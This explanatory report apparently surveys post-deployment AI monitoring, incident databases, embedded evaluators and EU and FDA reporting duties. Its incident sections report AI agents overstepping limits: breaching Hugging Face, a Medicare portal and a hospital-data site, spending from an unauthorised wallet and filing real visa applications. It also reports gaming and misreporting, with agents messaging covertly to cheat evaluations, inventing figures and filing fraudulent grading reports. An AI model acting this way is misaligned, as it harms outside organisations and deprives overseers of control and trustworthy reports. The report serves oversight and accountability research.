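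The analysts might learn that many people asked for help with tax forms, but not what any one person asked. Clio sorts conversations by content, so it can also find uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search results. The accounts' prompts all had a similar structure, which was hard to notice in any single conversation.

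To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the grouping works on clear examples. Accuracy on real traffic could be lower, because real conversations shift between topics and because models produced both the test data and the summaries.

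The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare harms. If 100 harmful sessions in 10 million concern many different subjects, Clio may discard them as small groups or absorb them into larger, harmless ones. Clio therefore can't replace a monitor that checks each session. The privacy protection also depends on models following instructions and has no mathematical guarantee. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

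### Measuring harm across all users

Providers can use the same kind of automated reading to estimate how common a problem is. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages contain such signs.

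These are signs in what people wrote, not diagnoses. Some of those people would have had psychosis or mania without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The figure also covers only one week, and the share over a year would be higher if different people were affected in different weeks.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in detection. If the detector caught 80% of the affected users and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms, and the true share would be about 0.025%. If it caught half of the affected users and flagged no one wrongly, the true share would be 0.14%. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI warned that, because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

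*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader risk, "disempowerment potential", in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. This is the risk that a conversation will leave someone with distorted beliefs about reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, the model might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, declare the user's partner manipulative, or write a message to the partner that the user sends unchanged.

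They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample), for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 (roughly 710) and for distorted actions in one in 6,000 (roughly 250). Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or their health. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others. A provider that relied on thumbs-up ratings could therefore mistake this problem for a success, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

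The study measured risk more than harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did afterwards. Its results aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted people while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week can appear 20 times in the study's count. Both companies studied their own products with data that outsiders can't examine.

### Problems that people report first

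Automated monitors miss many faults that users and engineers notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the others.

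"Incident" here means a fault in a service, whether or not it harmed anyone. Of the severe incidents the team examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance, such as slow responses, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output, including malfunctioning content filters. Users often had to report bad output because the service was running normally and returned no error.

The gap between 38.3% and 13.7% is partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Those monitors may have improved since 2024. But the records include only detected incidents, so the number that both people and monitors missed is unknown.

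Reports from people also took longer to deal with. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with 9.3% of automated reports, which usually named the failing service and often linked to instructions for fixing it. The shop could reduce this delay with a "report a problem" button that attaches the session number and model version to the customer's complaint.

### Blind spots

A business that runs its own copy of a published model can install filters and keep logs, but a criminal can leave them out. The developer does not see the conversations in either case, so it may learn of a problem only from a victim, a journalist or a researcher.

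Some business customers have agreements that bar the provider from storing their data. The provider can still run a fast filter on each request, but investigators can't read the conversation or search logs later. If the customer keeps no records either, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Other harms come from requests spread across several companies' assistants. A fraudster might ask one assistant to copy the layout of a bank's login page, a second to write a polite email about account security and a third to translate it into Polish. An honest web designer or bank employee could make any of these requests, so each provider's monitor may correctly flag nothing. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way to trace a model's output or use downstream, though companies may do more than they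 publish.

*Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* proposes combining information about which businesses have adopted a model, how people use the resulting applications and what incidents follow. This could reveal patterns that no single company can find. It would also pool sensitive data from many companies, which would worsen the privacy problem that Clio is meant to solve for one company.

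### Who checks the monitors

Testing a model can't show whether its developer monitors it well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to alarms. Outsiders need to work inside the company for a time to check these procedures.

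METR had done some of this by early 2026. It tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses, but judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

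Both companies then announced longer arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, and its rules also cover conflicts of interest and disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes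 six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

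Apollo's team will study training, evaluations and agents used inside OpenAI, and Transluce's will study evaluations. Neither pilot includes checking how OpenAI monitors its customers' conversations. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers of its reports should be able to tell which systems passed inspection and which ones Apollo wasn't allowed to inspect.

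## How incidents come to light and how they are counted

Several AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems during 2026. In some cases outsiders noticed before the developer did, and in others nobody noticed for months.

The best-documented case began when OpenAI tested how well its models, including an unreleased research model, could attack software. The test used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers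 and obtained a limited amount of private data, but none of this improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. But in late May, about seven weeks before the alert, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the messages. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed.

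In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the notice to September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

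*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In another test, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the police later criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report it.

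OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator spotted the agents' edits in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network started browsing the site, and the edits stopped the next day. Researchers and journalists made the incident public in September.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected organisation knew |
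|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring |
| Medicare portal | June | About a month before telling the government | September |
| German wiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | June, from a moderator |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Better monitors would have shortened only some of these delays. Nobody at Anthropic saw the police tip for about two months, which was a failure of detection. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but withheld the news while it investigated. It also knew about the wiki, but had historically treated such behaviour as a research question to write up in its publications. Fischer and Presta describe another case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told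 the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

### Going back through old records

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, more than 141,000 runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three of them a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. The models were doing a standard hacking exercise, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Michigan Public notes that these models, unlike OpenAI's, showed no sign of trying to cheat.

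Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case from January that nobody had found until August. It scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The UK government's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found another incident. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was intentionally given internet access for this test.

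The date of a discovery usually comes from the company that made it. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. The answer matters because, as at OpenAI, someone may have seen a warning sign well before the official discovery.

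### OpenAI's 19 cases

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The first six reports all concerned training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model in training left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient. In another, a model invented earnings figures for a California county after failing to find the real ones. Forlini (2026) judged that none of the six seemed as serious as the Hugging Face breach (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

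By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, with most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four added most recently, all of which happened in June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four "critical". In one of these, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In a less serious case, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

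The hospital case also shows how an automated check can miss misconduct. Another model graded the agent's research. It marked some answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag how the agent had got them.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI chose what to publish. The 19 reports still establish that each kind of behaviour happens, because one well-documented case is enough for that. They also show that OpenAI often took months to find out. They can't show how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI did not publish how many runs it searched or how many cases it left out. They also can't show whether OpenAI's agents are worse than anyone else's, because a company that searches carefully and publishes the results will have a longer list than one that doesn't.

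The cluster in May and June is also hard to interpret. The models in training then may have behaved unusually badly, or OpenAI may have searched those months most closely after the Hugging Face breach. Since the incidents, the company has cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, which could have reduced later cases. Slow discovery would produce the same pattern. If a case typically takes three months to find, a list published in mid-October will lack most of the cases that happened after mid-July.

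### How the databases define an incident

Public databases cover many developers and depend mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident and group reports of the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors sent 84% of the submissions, so the database largely reflects what those people read.

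The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. The OECD monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although the two probably draw on many of the same stories.

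The MIT AI Incident Tracker focuses on classifying incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it sorts them by cause (whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened) and by type of risk, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

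The collections treat near misses differently, as do the US federal practices on incidents during training and evaluation.

| Source | What counts as an incident | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event that leads to one of a list of harms | Labelled separately as hazards |
| AIAAIC, another public repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or may cause harm | Included |
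| US federal practices | An agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside | Defined separately, as events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident |

The OECD's hazards include forecasts of harm as well as specific events such as near misses. For example, its entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is about a company's warning. According to the AI-generated explanation beneath it, the entry is a hazard because no harm had occurred but the models could plausibly lead to some.

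The visa applications would fall in different places under these definitions. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident under the federal practices, because the model went beyond the practice environment. The OECD monitor might label it a hazard, since the department processed none of the applications. In the AI Incident Database it could be a near harm. (Whether a case meets a legal threshold for reporting is another matter.)

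It is also unclear whether to count this as 20 incidents (one for each application), two (one for May and one for August) or one (because the same model made the same mistake each time). Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem and add that nobody has settled how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people or deployments. OpenAI reported the notes on subservience as a single case, although the behaviour had occurred 27 times.

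### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an event must pass through to reach a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Because the losses multiply, modest differences at each stage become large ones by the end. Suppose a dramatic event has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages and a quiet one has a 50% chance. The dramatic event reaches the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the quiet one 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). With these invented percentages, the database would record dramatic harms 34 times as often as quiet ones, even if both were equally common.

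The incidents most likely to be reported are sudden, shocking and obviously to do with AI, and affect articulate people who speak English. One example is a chatbot's outrageous reply that spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The people refused credit may never learn why, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

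News coverage can also inflate a count. The OECD monitor groups articles in a four-day window, so a lawsuit or an anniversary article months later may create a second entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

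The AI Incident Database contained two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many people or conversations each entry covered, and the estimated total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statistics on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

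### More harm or more use?

Even a perfect count of incidents would rise if more people used AI. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 300 in a year while sessions rise from 10 million to 60 million. The rate halves, from 10 to 5 incidents per million sessions, even though the count triples. Sessions are the exposure here, meaning the opportunities for harm to occur.

Reporting may change as well. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

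reported incidents = sessions × harms per session × share of harms reported

A rise from 100 to 300 reports is consistent with either a falling or a steady rate of harm, depending on how the share of harms reported changed. If journalists became more interested in AI and the share rose from 1% to 2%, the number of harms rose from 10,000 to 15,000, while the rate fell from 1,000 to 250 per million sessions. If the share fell from 2% to 1%, the number of harms rose from 5,000 to 30,000, and the rate stayed at 500 per million sessions.

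The incident rate also depends on what the incidents are counted against. Anthropic's first three cases amount to about one in 47,000 cybersecurity test runs, while its four cases in 481 million transcripts amount to about one in 120 million. The first rate is more useful for judging the risk of such tests, because in each run a model was trying to break into something. Most of the transcripts presumably gave the model no such opportunity, so including them makes the rate much lower.

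Mengesha and colleagues built their framework on this distinction. An analyst starts with a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately in two periods, using direct measurements if there are any, then combinations of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree to within a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The two trends then determine one of four labels:

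| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example was how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support for them. No public source gave this figure, so they estimated it from other data. They calculated that the number of US chatbot users grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of them in the United States (roughly 18%), and ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbots. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They used test results that OpenAI had also published to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model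 responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The label is therefore "mitigating", even though the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those margins. The result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time and "escalating" 9.8% of the time. In the remaining 31.6%, the trends were too weak to classify.

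The improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. If those apps improved less than ChatGPT, the true fall was smaller. OpenAI's test conversations were also deliberately challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. That would inflate the counts in the table but affect the trend less, since it applies to both years.

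The annual totals also don't show when things changed. On these assumptions, the share of bad responses did not improve for the first 19 months, then fell sharply over a few months in 2025. Someone comparing only the two years might credit the improvement to a law or safety campaign from early 2025 that had no effect.

The method works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by comparing it with the whole population at risk, since nobody knows how many people the fraudsters tried to deceive. They recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms too private or widespread to appear as separate incidents.

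### What public records contain about monitoring

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether organisations had been monitoring the systems that failed. From 1,365 records, they kept the 480 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of deployed systems, excluding scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and similar cases. A program then searched the reports for keywords and other evidence that the organisation had followed the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

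Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought 456 of the 480 incidents (95%) to light, and internal monitoring found the other 24. In 77.1% of the cases there was no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. Monitoring met the Act's standard at least partly in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. Organisations often acted once the harm was public, and 57.5% of the incidents led to a recall, suspension or removal of the system.

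Much of that last gap comes from the method. The program relied partly on how an incident came to light to classify whether the organisation had monitored its system, so an incident detected by internal monitoring counted as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. The result gives little support to Mumtaz and colleagues' suggestion that better monitoring would raise compliance from below 10% to above 85%.

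The 95% figure is also a poor estimate of how often outsiders find faults first. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that problems a company notices and fixes quietly rarely reach the news, and so rarely reach the database. In Microsoft's internal records, by contrast, automated monitors reported most of the incidents in its generative AI services. The two collections cover different kinds of event, but much of the difference probably comes from how each gathers its cases.

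The lack of a public record is also weak evidence that a safeguard was missing. Journalists rarely describe a company's monitoring procedures, and many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed. Mumtaz and colleagues don't present their codes as legal findings, and they leave checking the program's coding against experts' judgements to future work. The study does show how little the public can learn about monitoring from reports of its failures. EU law requires an assessment of the system's effect on people's data for high-risk uses, but only 0.4% of the incidents had a public trace of one.

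### Reports from outside the large developers

OpenAI and Anthropic could search millions of transcripts because they had stored them. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has no such records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this calls for independent reporting by people throughout the supply chain. They were responding to a New York law that applies to developers of the models that are most expensive to train. They think training cost is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because the danger also depends on how independently the agent acts, which tools it has and where people use it.

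Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 research from the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and adapt its strategy as it spread. They note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloads were of tools meant for unconstrained settings. The research shows that a small model could do serious damage, though it doesn't document a case where one has. If one did, the first person to notice might be a network administrator at a school, who has no obvious place to report it and little reason to spend an afternoon filling in a form. Matias and Zhang therefore want systems that make reporting quicker and easier.

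Making incidents easier to report would bring in more unchecked reports. A customer may blame an AI system for a clerk's mistake, or a company may exaggerate a rival's failure. Matias and Zhang themselves note that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing incidents, and they call for strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can give a model an incentive to mislead investigators, a problem researchers have no reliable way to solve.

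That warning applies especially to reports written by AI systems. Two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). An agent could be a useful witness, since it may see messages that no person reads. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an AI system, and in OpenAI's case of 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

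Checking a report takes evidence that many independent reporters won't have. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report based on its logs, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. Someone who sees a downloaded model misbehave on a friend's laptop may have only a screenshot. One of the classification schemes in the AI Incident Database partly addresses this by marking each judgement about an incident's technical cause as "known" or "potential". If a database's editors marked whole reports this way, they could keep the screenshot as a lead, look for similar reports about the same model, and leave the incident out of the count until someone had confirmed it.

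## Legal duties to monitor, report and seek approval for changes

OpenAI published its 19 cases voluntarily, but some laws require companies to do one or more of three things: collect evidence about a product after release, tell an authority when certain events happen, and get the product approved again when it changes. Suppose the online shop buys software that ranks job applicants. The supplier might have to track whether the software treats men and women equally, report any unequal treatment, and have a new version assessed before selling it.

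A duty to report is weak without a duty to collect evidence. The reporting deadline usually starts when a company becomes aware of an event, so a company that doesn't collect evidence may never have anything to report.

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed their own laws.

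| Law | Collect evidence | Report events | Get changes approved | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Yes | No | In force since January 2026 |
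| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Partly | Yes | No | Take effect at the start of 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is put to one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending or policing. It can also be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The shop's recruitment software would be high-risk, but its refund assistant would not, so the duties in this part of the Act would not apply to the assistant.

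Article 72 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan in advance and include it in the system's technical documentation.

The article sets no sample size or alarm threshold. A supplier that checks 200 decisions a month and one that checks 4,000 could both have a plan, but the first would miss most of the small changes that the second would find. The Act originally required the European Commission to set a binding template. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced this requirement with one for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027.

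Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If hospital software wrongly ranks a patient as low priority and a nurse therefore delays treatment, any death or serious harm that results counts, even though the software caused it indirectly. A wrong ranking that the nurse corrects in time does not count, because the definition leaves out near misses.

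The deadline depends on the harm. The table also gives the deadlines in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025.

| Harm | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
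| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, and Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states, so a provider whose recruitment software discriminates across Europe may have two days to report instead of 15.

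Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that wants to repair a fault within the hour therefore needs to preserve a copy of the faulty version or notify the authorities first.

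Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The Digital Omnibus makes an exception for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. Their providers report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system whose provider has its legal representative in Ireland harms someone in Poland, the law requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but includes no such requirement for the Polish one.

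### What the EU has postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply mainly from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a "heavier than expected" burden to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

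The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and does not mention monitoring or reporting. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so there are no systems for Articles 72 and 73 to apply to. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, though the 2027 date for the monitoring template supports it.

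Companies preparing for Article 73 have only draft guidance to work from. The Commission issued it in September 2025, when it still expected the article to apply from August 2026. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the definition of a serious incident because it uses terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined.

### General-purpose models

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026). Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay.

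The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, whereas the Act only requires reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to gather information about their models after release, give some independent evaluators access, update the AI Office on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

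The Commission has published a form for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Approving changes in advance

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment.

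Article 15(4) also requires providers of the same systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, a lender's software might refuse loans to people from one district and then learn only from borrowers elsewhere, so it never receives the data that would correct its mistake. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of either provision, but it postponed Article 15 along with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

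The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, under a 2022 law. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a new device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

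In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that estimates the risk of sepsis in adult hospital patients. Its authorised plan lets the company retrain the software every three months on new records, using the same kinds of data. Before each release, the company must test the software on 400 new sepsis cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share it catches must lie entirely above 75%, and false alarms must be no more frequent than in the version the FDA authorised.

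- **Permitted.** A retrained version catches 328 of the 400 cases, or 82%, with no more false alarms than the authorised version. The confidence interval runs from about 78% to 86%, so the company can release it.
- **Not permitted.** Another version adds children's wards and catches 90% of the children's cases. It needs a new application despite the better result, because the plan covers only adults.

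An adult version that caught 312 of the 400 cases, or 78%, would also fail, because its interval starts at about 74%. The plan compares a new version's false alarms with those of the authorised version rather than the previous release, so small declines in performance can't add up unnoticed.

The EU rules would treat the two main versions much as the FDA's would. The first could have been foreseen in the assessment, while the second changes the system's intended purpose. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan for medical devices, whereas for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the EU assessment itself. A provider could write a lenient plan, and an authority might examine it only after something had gone wrong.

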